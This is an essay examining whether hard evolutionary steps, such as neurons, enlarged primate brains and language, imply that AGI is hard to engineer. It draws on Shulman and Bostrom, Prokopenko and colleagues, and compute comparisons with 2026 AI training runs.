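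Crows, elephants and dolphins evolved sophisticated brains in separate lineages. Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence against any extremely hard step between primitive nervous systems and brains like these. If they are right, this stage needed neither a rare accident nor a design that was hard to find.

The calculation assumes that the lineages succeeded or failed independently, but lineages with a common ancestor share any luck that the ancestor had. Eyes evolved separately many times, yet they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, inherited from a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the wormlike ancestor of octopuses and humans may likewise have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible, and that this feature may have been extremely improbable.

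### Similar circuits from different cells

Biologists can compare bird and mammal brains cell by cell to check how much both inherited from their common ancestor. A mammal's neocortex is a sheet of neurons in six layers. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, and one of these, the dorsal ventricular ridge, seems to do similar work. Both structures develop from the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates have.

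In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that the two structures had similar wiring, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited that wiring from a common ancestor. The anatomist Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the structures grow from different parts of the pallium, which suggested that they had evolved separately. The disagreement lasted for decades, partly because each side kept to its own method.

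In one of three studies published in *Science* in February 2025, researchers tracked neurons in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits were very similar, but the neurons formed in different places, at different times and in a different order. Ikerbasque's *Birds have developed complex brains independently of mammals*, an announcement from the lead researcher's institution, reports that bird and mammal neurons also use different sets of genes to establish their identities.

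The second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, were the same in birds as in the other animals. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, were similar in the hippocampal regions but, with a few exceptions, had diverged in the rest of the pallium. The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. In inhibitory neurons, these stretches were also very similar across species.

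Specialists still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was closer to the truth. Quanta Magazine reports that Maria Tosches favours Puelles, while Onur Güntürkün thinks the findings fit Karten's ideas better. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* reports that cell populations with common gene programs persist in vertebrate forebrains that look very different. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have inherited many of the same parts and then evolved similar circuits separately.

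Crows are useful evidence because natural selection seems to have produced this sort of circuit more than once, from different cells. If their circuits were copies of an ancestral one, they would add little to what we know from mammals, and if they worked on quite different principles, a crow's abilities might tell us little about how ours evolved. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that crows and parrots, with brains of 1 to 25 grams, perform as well as chimpanzees, with brains of about 400 grams. It lists four features that birds and mammals evolved separately and that complex cognition may require, including a region like the prefrontal cortex and a large number of neurons that combine information.

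### Neurons could still hide a hard step

Octopuses, crows and elephants all inherited neurons from their common ancestor, so they are not evidence about how hard it was for neurons to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once and could therefore have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. Biologists now dispute that they evolved only once, because comb jellies, which are soft-bodied sea animals, may have evolved neurons separately. If they did, evolving neurons was probably not very hard either.

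If the evolution of neurons was hard, it was more likely a complexity step than a chance event, since a cell that sends signals is of little use without others that respond. But single-celled organisms already used electrical and chemical signals, so early animals may have adapted existing parts. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models of single neurons predict well how real neurons behave. This is some evidence against a hidden difficulty, though the models could be missing something important.

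The dates of evolutionary events do not help much in answering this question. Nervous systems are older than the common ancestor of octopuses and humans but less than a billion years old, so there could have been one hard step at the origin of neurons and another at the appearance of humans.

### From clever animals to people

Even if a crow's intelligence was easy to evolve, ours may not have been. Shulman offers three interpretations of animal intelligence: human-level intelligence may also evolve fairly easily, there may be a hard step between a crow's or chimpanzee's intelligence and ours, or our common ancestor with these animals may have had a nervous system that happened to be easy to extend. Octopus brains are so unlike ours, and the ancestor's nervous system was so simple, that any such luck must have been in something very basic.

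Animal minds may also be dead ends. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which outplay people but are hard to adapt to other tasks. An octopus or crow brain could likewise work well at its present level but be difficult to build on. This is less likely for crows than for octopuses, because bird and mammal brain circuits are similar. Crows may also have been limited by weight rather than wiring, since a flying bird cannot carry a very heavy head.

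The absence of other species with human-level intelligence is weak evidence that it was hard to evolve, because humans may have prevented others from evolving it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the niche of dominant tool user. Suppose that animals as clever as crows took 50 million years on average to reach human level, and that the first species to do so took over the planet within 100,000 years. Any given rival lineage would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting there in that time. Almost every species that got there first would therefore be alone at that level, even though reaching it was not hard.

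### An enlarged primate brain

The final stage may have needed very little new design. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* summarises work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who developed a way to count the neurons in whole brains and used it on many mammals. Primates pack more neurons into a given volume than other mammals, and a human brain has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's.

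Apart from that number, the human brain is what we should expect of a primate. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, it has the usual mass for its number of neurons. Its ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex (the brain's outer layer) to neurons elsewhere is also normal, and at least one other primate has a higher ratio.

Enlarging the brain may have required only a few genetic changes. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* explains that human brains got bigger mainly by continuing the rapid growth of the foetal brain into early infancy, which involved changes in the activity of a few regulators. The trend towards larger brains is also much older than humans. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* reports that primate brains have been growing relative to their bodies for more than 55 million years, and that this growth sped up in hominins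 (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees).

A larger brain might be enough to explain human thought. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human brains can store more information than those of other primates and pass more of it between systems such as memory and attention. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human intelligence to one special ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds. These theories differ on which ability matters, and none explains why people are also better at the others.

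If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, other primates should partly succeed at tasks that supposedly only humans can do, and fail as the tasks get longer. In one experiment they describe, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one- or two-stage solutions to puzzle boxes, but only children aged three to four could copy a three-stage solution.

A small increase in capacity can also make a new kind of thought possible. To understand a clause nested inside another, a listener has to remember the unfinished outer clause while dealing with the inner one. Someone who can keep track of only one unfinished clause will understand one level of nesting but get lost at two, so a little more memory would let them understand sentences they couldn't before.

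Neanderthals are a problem for the simplest version of this view, because their brains were about as large as ours. *Towards correlative archaeology of the human mind* infers that brain size alone does not make us modern humans. Neanderthals may have had a different number or arrangement of neurons, but we can't check this directly because fossil skulls don't preserve neurons.

Enlargement also does not explain why only one lineage went so far. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy shortage that still limits the brains of other apes. Cooking may explain how, since cooked food yields more energy. In that case, the obstacle was feeding a larger brain rather than designing one.

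### Was language a separate threshold?

Prokopenko and colleagues think that human intelligence needed more than a larger brain. They argue that symbolic language, like the genetic code, was an algorithmic bottleneck, where a code and the means of interpreting it have to become established together. Words have meaning only by convention, so listeners need shared rules to understand them, and those rules last only if a community uses the language.

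As with the genetic code, they describe two games that depend on each other. In the language game, speakers would find it easiest to use one signal for everything, while listeners would prefer a different signal for each thing, so a useful language has to balance these preferences. The other is the Stag Hunt, a cooperation game in which hunters do best by working together but risk going hungry if their partners don't cooperate.

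Suppose a hunter who catches hares alone gets 3 units of food. Two who hunt a stag together get 4 each, but a stag hunter whose partner does not turn up gets nothing. Hunting stags is then better only if the partner turns up more than three quarters of the time. A few shared words could make partners that reliable, but the words are worth learning mainly in groups that already cooperate. If either cooperation or language breaks down, the other can break down too, which is why Prokopenko and colleagues again infer a narrow path.

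Prokopenko and colleagues think that many lineages approach the threshold and then get diverted from it. They point to animals that seem to have come close. According to recent findings, birds and whales communicate in increasingly structured ways. Honey bees use a dance to tell others where distant food is, but they cannot put one message inside another or say that something is not so, and the dance leaves no lasting record.

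These near misses fit the capacity view equally well, since it also predicts partial success in other species. A better test is whether people with no common language develop one when they live together. Deaf children in Nicaragua came close to this situation when new schools brought them together in the late 1970s and 1980s, and within about a generation they had developed a sign language with its own grammar. Their brains may already have been adapted to language, so this does not show that the first language was easy to evolve. But it suggests that agreeing on a shared language is not the main difficulty once brains can learn one.

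Early forms of language would probably also have been useful. A few words for food or danger out of sight would help even two people, without any grammar. Prokopenko and colleagues describe a long build-up, including the use of ochre, a mineral pigment, from about 400,000 to 320,000 years ago and art from about 70,000 to 50,000 years ago. They do not estimate how often a group that got that far would fail.

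Their proposal can be tested because it predicts that human languages balance the efforts of speakers and listeners almost optimally and that animal communication does not. Evidence from early signs is harder to interpret. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* reports that hunter-gatherers in Central Europe made sequences of signs that could carry about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of Mesopotamian writing. People therefore seem to have had the mental capacity for such a system some 35,000 years before they used one like it to keep records. This supports the capacity view but does not show how language began.

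The final stage looks more like gradual enlargement of a primate brain than an intrinsic-complexity hard step. The case for a separate language threshold is weaker, because it relies on a model with no measured rates and early language probably had useful intermediate forms. There could still have been one hard step since the split from chimpanzees, but we could not tell from the dates how hard it was.

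### Asteroids and vanishing fruit

Some explanations attribute human intelligence to luck outside the brain, such as the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, other than birds, 66 million years ago. Older estimates from fossils suggest that the maximum brain size relative to body size stopped increasing during the age of dinosaurs and began increasing again soon afterwards. If dinosaurs had been holding mammals back, elephants and crows may owe their intelligence to the same accident as humans do, which would make them much weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily. This objection applies less to octopuses, because the extinction may not have changed life in the sea in the same way.

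Even if an impact was necessary, it would not have been a hard step by itself. Asteroids of that size hit the Earth roughly once every one hundred million to few hundred million years. At one every 200 million years, the chance of none in a billion years is less than 1 per cent. A hard step would have to be something more specific, such as an impact severe enough to remove the dominant animals but mild enough to spare the ancestors of intelligent ones.

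Better fossil evidence could support the asteroid explanation by showing that brain size had levelled off in several unrelated groups long before the impact and rose in the survivors afterwards. Similar patterns after other mass extinctions would help to show that extinction was the cause. If brains were already growing steadily before the impact, the explanation would be much weaker.

An accident could also have happened at the origin of primates. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* describes primates' steady increase in relative brain size as unique among mammals, and suggests causes such as social life, diet or precise control of the hands by eye. But an increase that lasted 55 million years suggests continued selection more than one accident, and crows, which aren't primates, also became intelligent.

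A third possibility is that human intelligence arose from a brief ecological opportunity. Prokopenko and colleagues quote the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, who suggests that early *Homo erectus* faced starvation when fruit disappeared but the carcasses of large animals were plentiful. To use a carcass, an individual had to tell others about something they could not see, persuade them to come, and cooperate closely with them. That gave early humans a reason to develop signals for absent things, and language could grow from those signals.

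Bees also need to tell each other about distant food, and they evolved a signal for it but not language. Szathmáry's explanation for the difference is that *Homo erectus* already had a large brain and probably considerable social skill. If so, the opportunity would have mattered only to a species that was already prepared for it, and how rare it was depends on how often such species faced a similar change in food supply.

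Archaeologists could test this by looking for evidence that cooperative scavenging of large animals began when fruit became scarce, and that signs of symbolic communication followed. They could also look for evidence that other hominins lived the same way. If several did and each developed symbols separately, the opportunity was probably enough to set off language in a large-brained hominin. If only one of them developed symbols, the others must have lacked something else.

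## Which kind of hard step says anything about how hard AGI is to engineer?

Whether human intelligence came from an accident, a difficult design or simple brain enlargement matters for AGI only if engineers would face the same difficulty. They would not face it in most of the hard steps biologists have proposed.

### Four conditions

A hard step is evidence that AGI is hard to build only if all of these are true:

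1. AGI needs the function that the step produced.
2. The step was hard because working designs were scarce or hard to reach, and not because life had to wait for a rare event or a change in the planet.
3. Engineers have to look for the design among the same possibilities and under the same constraints.
4. Engineers have no much better way of looking than mutation and selection.

A function here means what the product does. Aeroplanes need lift but not feathers, and AGI needs something that does what neurons do, but not neurons. Which functions count also depends on the definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, whether or not the system pursues goals of its own. AGI in that sense needs memory, learning, reasoning and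 language. A definition that required a body able to grow and repair itself would add many more biological functions.

Evolution and engineers can face different constraints even when they produce the same function. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, point out that the human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. They suggest that people might now be able to improve on the evolved brain because food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. A machine is even less constrained, since it has no birth canal and can use as much power as its owners will pay for. If large brains were rare because animals could not feed them, their rarity does not show how hard it is to design a mind.

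Engineers can also examine a working brain and copy whatever they understand of it. The ancestors of humans had no such model.

### The candidates

A single "no" breaks the link between a hard step and AGI, so a dash in the table means that an earlier answer was "no".

| Candidate step | Does AGI need the function? | Was the design the hard part? | Do engineers face the same search? | Do they lack a better method? |
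|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | No | Unknown | – | – |
| Genetic code | No, computers have their own codes | Probably | – | – |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | No, power stations supply the energy | Probably, if it was hard | – | – |
| Complex cells | No | Probably only in part | – | – |
| Animal bodies | No | Doubtful that they were hard | – | – |
| Neurons | Yes | Probably, if they were hard | Partly, but they can study real neurons | Unclear |
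| Crow-level cognition | Yes | No, it evolved repeatedly | – | – |
| Human-sized brains | Yes | Probably not | Partly, but without the limits on energy and head size | Unclear |
| Language | Yes | Disputed | Partly, but languages already exist | Unclear |

Only one of the five usual candidates, the origin of *Homo sapiens*, gets past the first question. Only one of Carter's original two candidates gets past it, the last breakthrough in brain development. Mills and colleagues interpret that breakthrough as a change in thought and behaviour after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees and bonobos.

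The evolution of neurons is the hard step most likely to involve a difficulty that AI engineers would also face. Shulman and Bostrom consider it fairly unlikely that Earth's geology or its luck with meteors would matter to AI designers, but somewhat less implausible that early neurons involved an extraordinarily hard design problem.

Language is a more complicated case. Prokopenko and colleagues think that what mattered was combining lasting symbolic memory outside the brain with the ability to put symbols inside other symbols. They think this combination would be just as important in dolphins or extraterrestrials, so if they are right, AGI needs it too. But in their account, the difficulty is that a shared code and its users have to appear together. Engineers still have to build a machine that can learn a language, but they do not have this problem, because people have already established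 thousands of languages and written a great deal in some of them.

### Why accidents drop out

An event can be extremely unlikely to happen by chance without being any harder to engineer. Suppose a bacterium gets into a suitable host once in ten billion years on one planet and once in ten billion billion years on another. On either planet, a researcher could inject the bacterium into the host with a needle in an afternoon.

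An AGI researcher usually does not need to repeat the merger in which one cell came to live inside another, since computers run on electricity. Only someone building AGI out of living cells would have any use for such a merger, and even that person could arrange one. Giger and colleagues put up to about 30 bacteria into a fungal cell with each injection. *Introducing carbon assimilation in yeasts using photosynthetic directed endosymbiosis* describes yeast with modified cyanobacteria inside that grew on light and carbon dioxide without any sugar. The team then engineered the yeast to make useful chemicals. Both teams had to do a good deal of further work to keep the partners together, but neither had to wait for a rare chance meeting.

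The same applies to environment-gated steps. Even if animals had to wait two billion years for oxygen, an engineer building AGI can get oxygen immediately and probably doesn't need it.

This reassurance has an important limit, because an engineer can arrange the event only if they know which one mattered. Biologists have worked out what the merger was from the genes it left behind. If the lucky event was a mutation in some early brain, nobody knows which mutation it was or what it did. The mutation may have been a hard step only because it seldom occurred, in which case many other changes might have worked equally well. Or it may have been one of very few changes that would work, in which case the difficulty was in the design.

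### What carries over from a hard design

Engineers also have to find any design that AGI needs, but they don't have to find it the way evolution did. Natural selection can build on an intermediate form only if its carriers survive and reproduce, while engineers can keep developing a machine that doesn't work yet.

In the hypothetical example of the five-protein pump, evolution needed about 10^40 births to get all five mutations, each a one-in-100-million event, into a single cell. An engineer who could change one protein at a time and test each change in the lab would need about 5 × 100 million, or 500 million, tests to find all five. That is still a lot of work, but it is about 10^31 times fewer trials than evolution needed.

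The saving depends on whether the engineer can recognise a good protein when the others are missing. If nothing happens until all five are right, the engineer faces the same 10^40 combinations, unless theory can rule most of them out. A theory that narrowed each protein to a thousand plausible changes would leave 10^15 combinations, too many to build by hand but perhaps not too many to check by computer. So the only difficulty that carries over from a complexity step to engineering is what remains after engineers have used all the theory and partial tests they have.

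Engineers can often create tests for partial progress, as Lenski and colleagues did when they rewarded their self-copying programs for simpler operations on the way to the hardest one. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that programmers could set intelligence tests of smoothly increasing difficulty, which few natural environments provide.

Intelligence may also have evolved slowly because its benefits seldom outweighed its drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom note that a cleverer animal may need more food and take longer to mature, and that where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of natural selection also acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. An engineer who wants intelligence can select for it directly. If this is why human-level intelligence was rare, then evolution's difficulty in producing it did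 not come from a scarcity of good designs.

Closed loops like that of the genetic code are especially hard for selection to build. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that evolution could not in general have established such a loop by a simple step-by-step search. Programmers regularly face a similar problem when they write a compiler, the program that translates a programming language into machine instructions, in the language it translates. They solve it by first writing a crude compiler in another language. This outside help lets them build the loop before they close it.

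Where engineers do rely on trial and error, their method can still differ from evolution's. An animal starts learning almost from scratch and makes an enormous number of small adjustments in its brain, but most of what it learned is lost when it dies. The next generation inherits slightly different genes and starts again. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that developers do not repeat this whole cycle for every improvement to an AI system, and therefore calls human evolution "a very bad reference class" for predicting what AI training will produce.

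If the two kinds of search are so different, ease for evolution also tells us less about engineers. But it is still better evidence of ease for engineers than hardness is of hardness. When selection has produced something repeatedly, such as eyes or the cognition of crows and octopuses, working versions must be common enough, and linked by enough useful intermediates, for a process without foresight to reach them. Those versions are also available to engineers, whatever method they use. When selection has failed to produce something, or has done so only once, scarcity of designs is only one of many possible reasons. The intermediates may have been useless, the animals may have lacked food, or the trait may not have been worth having.

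Even so, a step that was easy for evolution may still be hard for engineers. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that evolution has often achieved with primitive means what people cannot do with the latest technology. They accept that the right tool can make simple what was impossible for evolution, but they want a specific reason to think so in each case. Evolution also works on a scale that no laboratory can match. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 10^19 living insects, whose brains are all tested in the real world for free.

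### How much the kind of step matters

Learning that a hard step was an accident should change our view of AGI. Suppose there were three hard steps on the way to human intelligence, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being a design problem that engineers must also solve. If these chances are independent, the chance that none of the steps is such a problem is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent, so the chance that at least one is such a problem is 66 per cent.

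If biologists then prove that one of the steps was an accident, two are left and the chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. If a second also proves to be an accident, the chance falls to 30 per cent. If all three were accidents, none of the hard steps is evidence against AGI.

Proof that a step was a difficult design has a smaller effect than proof that it was an accident. A step's 30 per cent chance of transferring could come from four conditions with chances of 90, 70, 80 and 60 per cent, which multiply to about 30 per cent. Proving that the design was the hard part raises the 70 to 100 per cent, but the other three conditions remain uncertain, so the step's chance rises only to 43 per cent. The chance that at least one of the three steps transfers then rises from 66 to 72 per cent, whereas proof of an accident would have lowered it by 15 points.

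All these numbers are invented, and giving every step the same chance of transferring is unrealistic. The genetic code and complex cells should both get figures close to zero. If two of the steps have no chance of transferring and the third has a 60 per cent chance, the total is 60 per cent, even if biologists prove that the first two were accidents. We would therefore learn little directly about AGI from settling how mitochondria arose, and much more from evidence about neurons and human brains.

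The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose the only doubt about each step is whether engineers have a much better method than evolution. The answer is probably the same for all three steps. If so, either all of them transfer or none does, and the chance that at least one transfers is 30 per cent instead of 66. Now suppose instead that at most one step can be a shared design problem. The chance that one of them is would then be 90 per cent, and ruling out one step would lower it only to 86 per cent, because the other two would become more likely.

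An early accident can also be indirect evidence about how hard brains were to evolve. Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, and one explanation is that some step on the way to intelligence is extremely unlikely. If the merger that produced complex cells, for example, were rare enough to account for this by itself, there would be less reason to suspect that brains were also hard to evolve. That would slightly weaken the case that AGI is hard to build, even though engineers don't need to reproduce the merger.

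### Rerunning evolution on computers

So far, the question has been whether a hard step shows that good designs are difficult to find by any method. Shulman and Bostrom call the corresponding case for AGI the argument from problem difficulty. They distinguish it from the argument from evolutionary algorithms, in which programmers produce intelligence by running evolution on computers. A chance event does matter for that argument, because the programmers have to wait for it as life did.

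Suppose intelligence needs three hard steps in a fixed order, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening within a planet's habitable lifetime. The chance that all three happen in order within one lifetime is 0.01³/6, or about one in 6 million. A programmer who simulated planets one after another until one succeeded would need about 6 million runs.

One long run would take far less computation, since no ageing star would cut it short. Each step would take 100 lifetimes on average, or 300 for all three. Separate runs take so much more because they discard the progress of every planet that completed one or two steps and then ran out of time. The programmer could also save a copy of the population after each success and start many new runs from it, which would take about the same total computation but finish much sooner. But the programmer would need to recognise that a hard step had happened,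 which might not be obvious until long afterwards.

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor?* discusses the same problem for an estimate of how much computation AGI might need, based on all the computation done by evolution. It raises the worry that we cannot put any limit on how lucky the Earth was, so the extra computation needed to repeat that luck could make the estimate worthless. The discussion that follows partly answers this by noting that the chance of success grows as time to the power of the number of hard steps. If life on a planet has a one in 10^20 chance of producing intelligence in 10 billion years, a single run would have to be about 10^20 times longer to be likely to succeed if there was one hard step, but only 10^10 times longer with two and 100 times longer with ten. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists selection effects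 as multiplying the computation needed by up to a million. Any such figure depends heavily on how many hard steps there were and how many of them the programmer has to repeat.

A programmer can avoid most of them by starting later. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if the important ideas for AI are in the structure of nervous systems, a simulation needs to cover only the last billion years or less. It can begin with simple simulated neurons, which skips the origin of life, the genetic code and the merger. In the example of three steps, if the first two were accidents and the programmer starts after them, the number of runs falls from 6 million to 100.

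A chance event and a design that must arise all at once take the same compute to simulate if their average waiting times are equal. But a programmer can skip the chance event by specifying it directly, for instance by placing one simulated cell inside another. Skipping the design requires writing the finished design into the program, which the programmer can do only after solving the design problem.

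Accidents can take longer to occur in a simulation than they did in nature. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of about 5 × 10^30 living prokaryotes. If an accident could happen to any one of them, it would take about 5 × 10^18 times as long to occur in a simulated population of a trillion cells. Researchers who knew about the accident would insert it by hand instead of waiting, so in practice a rerun of evolution would be most vulnerable to lucky accidents that nobody has identified.

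### Could an accident hide a design?

An evolutionary accident may still bear on how hard AGI is to engineer, even if engineers can arrange the event deliberately. The merger was useful only because each cell already contained thousands of working genes. Similarly, Shulman raises the possibility that the common ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans happened to have a brain architecture that was easy to extend. If so, the accident was getting the right design, and engineers might have to find an equivalent one.

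Selection had already built both cells before they merged. If it did so gradually, that part was not hard, and if one of the earlier stages was hard, it should count as a separate step. A lucky mutation that produced an extensible brain is different, because we could not describe the mutation without describing the brain's design. By the free-trigger test, it is a complexity step.

Even a very lucky accident can specify only a limited amount of design. DNA has four letters, so a particular sequence of 33 letters turns up by chance about once in 10^20 tries. Even in Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, where intelligence evolves on one living planet in 10^1000, luck would specify only about 1,660 letters, the length of one or two bacterial genes. The genetic instructions that make a brain extensible could therefore be quite short and still be nearly impossible to find by blind search. Engineers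 would have an advantage because every human carries a copy of these instructions, though they would have to work out which part of the genome contains them and what they do.

This objection is a good reason to be careful about calling anything in the history of brains an accident, but it does not apply to the merger, because building a computer does not require a cell's genes.

### Dead ends

A poor design may also evolve easily and keep better ones from appearing. Shulman and Bostrom's example is an early nervous system that takes over but can never lead to human-level intelligence. If the Earth was lucky in its first design, we could not tell from the intelligence of other animals, because they all inherited that design. Prokopenko and colleagues describe a similar risk for the genetic code, where early, arbitrary assignments of amino acids could have become too entrenched to change.

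Shulman and Bostrom concede that engineers might get stuck in the same way, although people are better at abandoning one approach for another. Engineers can also try many designs, while a planet gets only one attempt. If one basic design in a thousand can be extended to human level, 999 planets in a thousand fail, but engineers would expect to succeed after about a thousand attempts. Ten teams that each take a year to try a design would need about a century. This kind of hard step therefore does make AGI harder to engineer, but it causes a delay instead of near-certain failure.

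The delay could be longer than this suggests. A design may look promising until somebody builds an expensive large version, and once an industry has built its equipment and trained its staff around one approach, the alternatives get less attention. The delay could also be much shorter if the teams learn from each other's failures, or if they learn from studying the brain which designs to try first.

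### Does the argument need evolution at all?

Shulman and Bostrom themselves raise a last difficulty. Someone who is optimistic enough about AI researchers will expect them to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution, so this person doesn't need the evolutionary argument and should hardly be troubled by evidence of hard steps. Someone who is very pessimistic about researchers will take little comfort from the fact that evolution produced intelligence.

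Evidence from evolution matters most to people who think engineers can solve moderately hard problems but not extremely hard ones. Suppose we measure a problem's difficulty by the number of blind trials needed to solve it, and that brains needed no more than 10^30. If engineers can solve only problems of up to 10^20 trials, we can't conclude that they can build AGI. If they can solve problems of up to 10^35, we can conclude that AGI is within reach, which we could not have known otherwise. If they can solve problems of up to 10^200, they would probably have succeeded anyway, so the evidence from evolution adds very little.

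The objection therefore means that only some people should care about hard steps. It also means that two people who agree completely about the history of life can still disagree about AGI, because they have different views of what engineers can do.

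## What does the record of AI so far add?

By the end of 2026, engineers had built machines that use language, write software and run experiments, so we no longer have to guess from the history of life how hard those abilities are to engineer. These abilities bear on the three proposed hard steps that engineers might also have found difficult: neurons, human-sized brains and language.

### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

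The length of task that AI systems can finish reliably has grown quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its best model in March 2024 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its successor could do tasks that take 12 hours. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, then found that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do tasks that take at least 16 hours, about the longest METR could measure without writing new tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

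Some of these abilities already exceed those of skilled people. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

The same month, Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

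Anthropic describes large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals and research directions, and in knowing when an approach is a dead end. These gaps were narrowing, at least for small decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. This shows improvement, but not that models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

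All these systems are artificial neural networks, made of simple units that add up their inputs and pass on a result. These units are much cruder than living neurons. If the evolution of neurons was a hard step, engineers did not have to reproduce whatever made it hard, since a rough imitation was enough. They also took the idea from what biologists knew about brains, rather than finding it by blind search. Making the networks larger has been one of the main ways to improve them, which fits the view that human thought came largely from enlarging a primate brain. If there was a threshold for language, it did not hold engineers up either.

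### Counting the operations

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to rerun the evolution of nervous systems, starting from the number of neurons alive at one time. They assume that each of the world's 10^19 insects has about 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, and multiply by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second with a very simple model and billions with a very detailed one. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the total by another billion.

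Their result is 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because even their least demanding models, which treat groups of neurons together, need about one operation per second for each neuron, and that gives 10^34. Over a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the published range is 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations, and the corrected range starts at 3 × 10^41.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated evolution's computation at about 10^41 operations in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra multiplied the computation done by all the nervous systems alive at a typical time by the roughly billion years that nervous systems have existed. The estimate served as a rough upper limit on the computation needed, since a method as inefficient as evolution should not need more than evolution used. GPT-3,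 the largest language model of that year, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so the limit was far out of reach.

Engineers have not needed to get anywhere near it. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to a December post by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

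| Process | Operations |
|---|---|
| A person growing up, in Cotra's estimate | About 10^24 |
| Training most of Anthropic's 2026 models | Under 10^26 |
| Evolution of nervous systems, in Cotra's estimate | About 10^41 |
| Evolution of nervous systems, in Shulman and Bostrom's published range | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |

The largest models may have used more. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" allows for this. But a model that used a hundred times as much would still have used 30 billion times less than the low end of the published range. Engineers must therefore have reached these abilities without repeating evolution's search.

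The computation used in a training run depends on the method as well as the problem, so it does not show that the designs were easy to find all along. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year engineers need about six times less training computation to reach the same capability, which comes to a factor of nearly 8,000 over five years. Good designs did not become that much more common in five years, so the drop reflects researchers getting better at finding and training them.

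The operation count for a training run also leaves out most of the search, because researchers try many ideas on the way to each model. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, partly because experiments use so much of it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. Counting those experiments would not close the gap, though, since even ten thousand extra runs of 10^26 operations would add only 10^30.

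Evolution's total computation is an equally poor measure of difficulty. Nearly all of it was insect brains doing the ordinary work of flying and feeding, and most of those insects were not on any path to human intelligence. To that extent the total overstates the search required, but it could greatly understate it if the Earth was lucky.

### Learning from what people wrote

Language models learn from human writing, an advantage that evolution never had. During pretraining, a model reads an enormous amount of text and practises predicting what comes next. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the pretraining score as a measure of how well the model compresses the information in text. That information includes facts, arguments, proofs and working programs, which people made using brains that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce.

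Training on text also provides much better feedback than natural selection does. A model trained on a trillion words gets a trillion corrections, each for one prediction. Natural selection acts on a whole animal through the number of offspring it leaves, which depends partly on luck.

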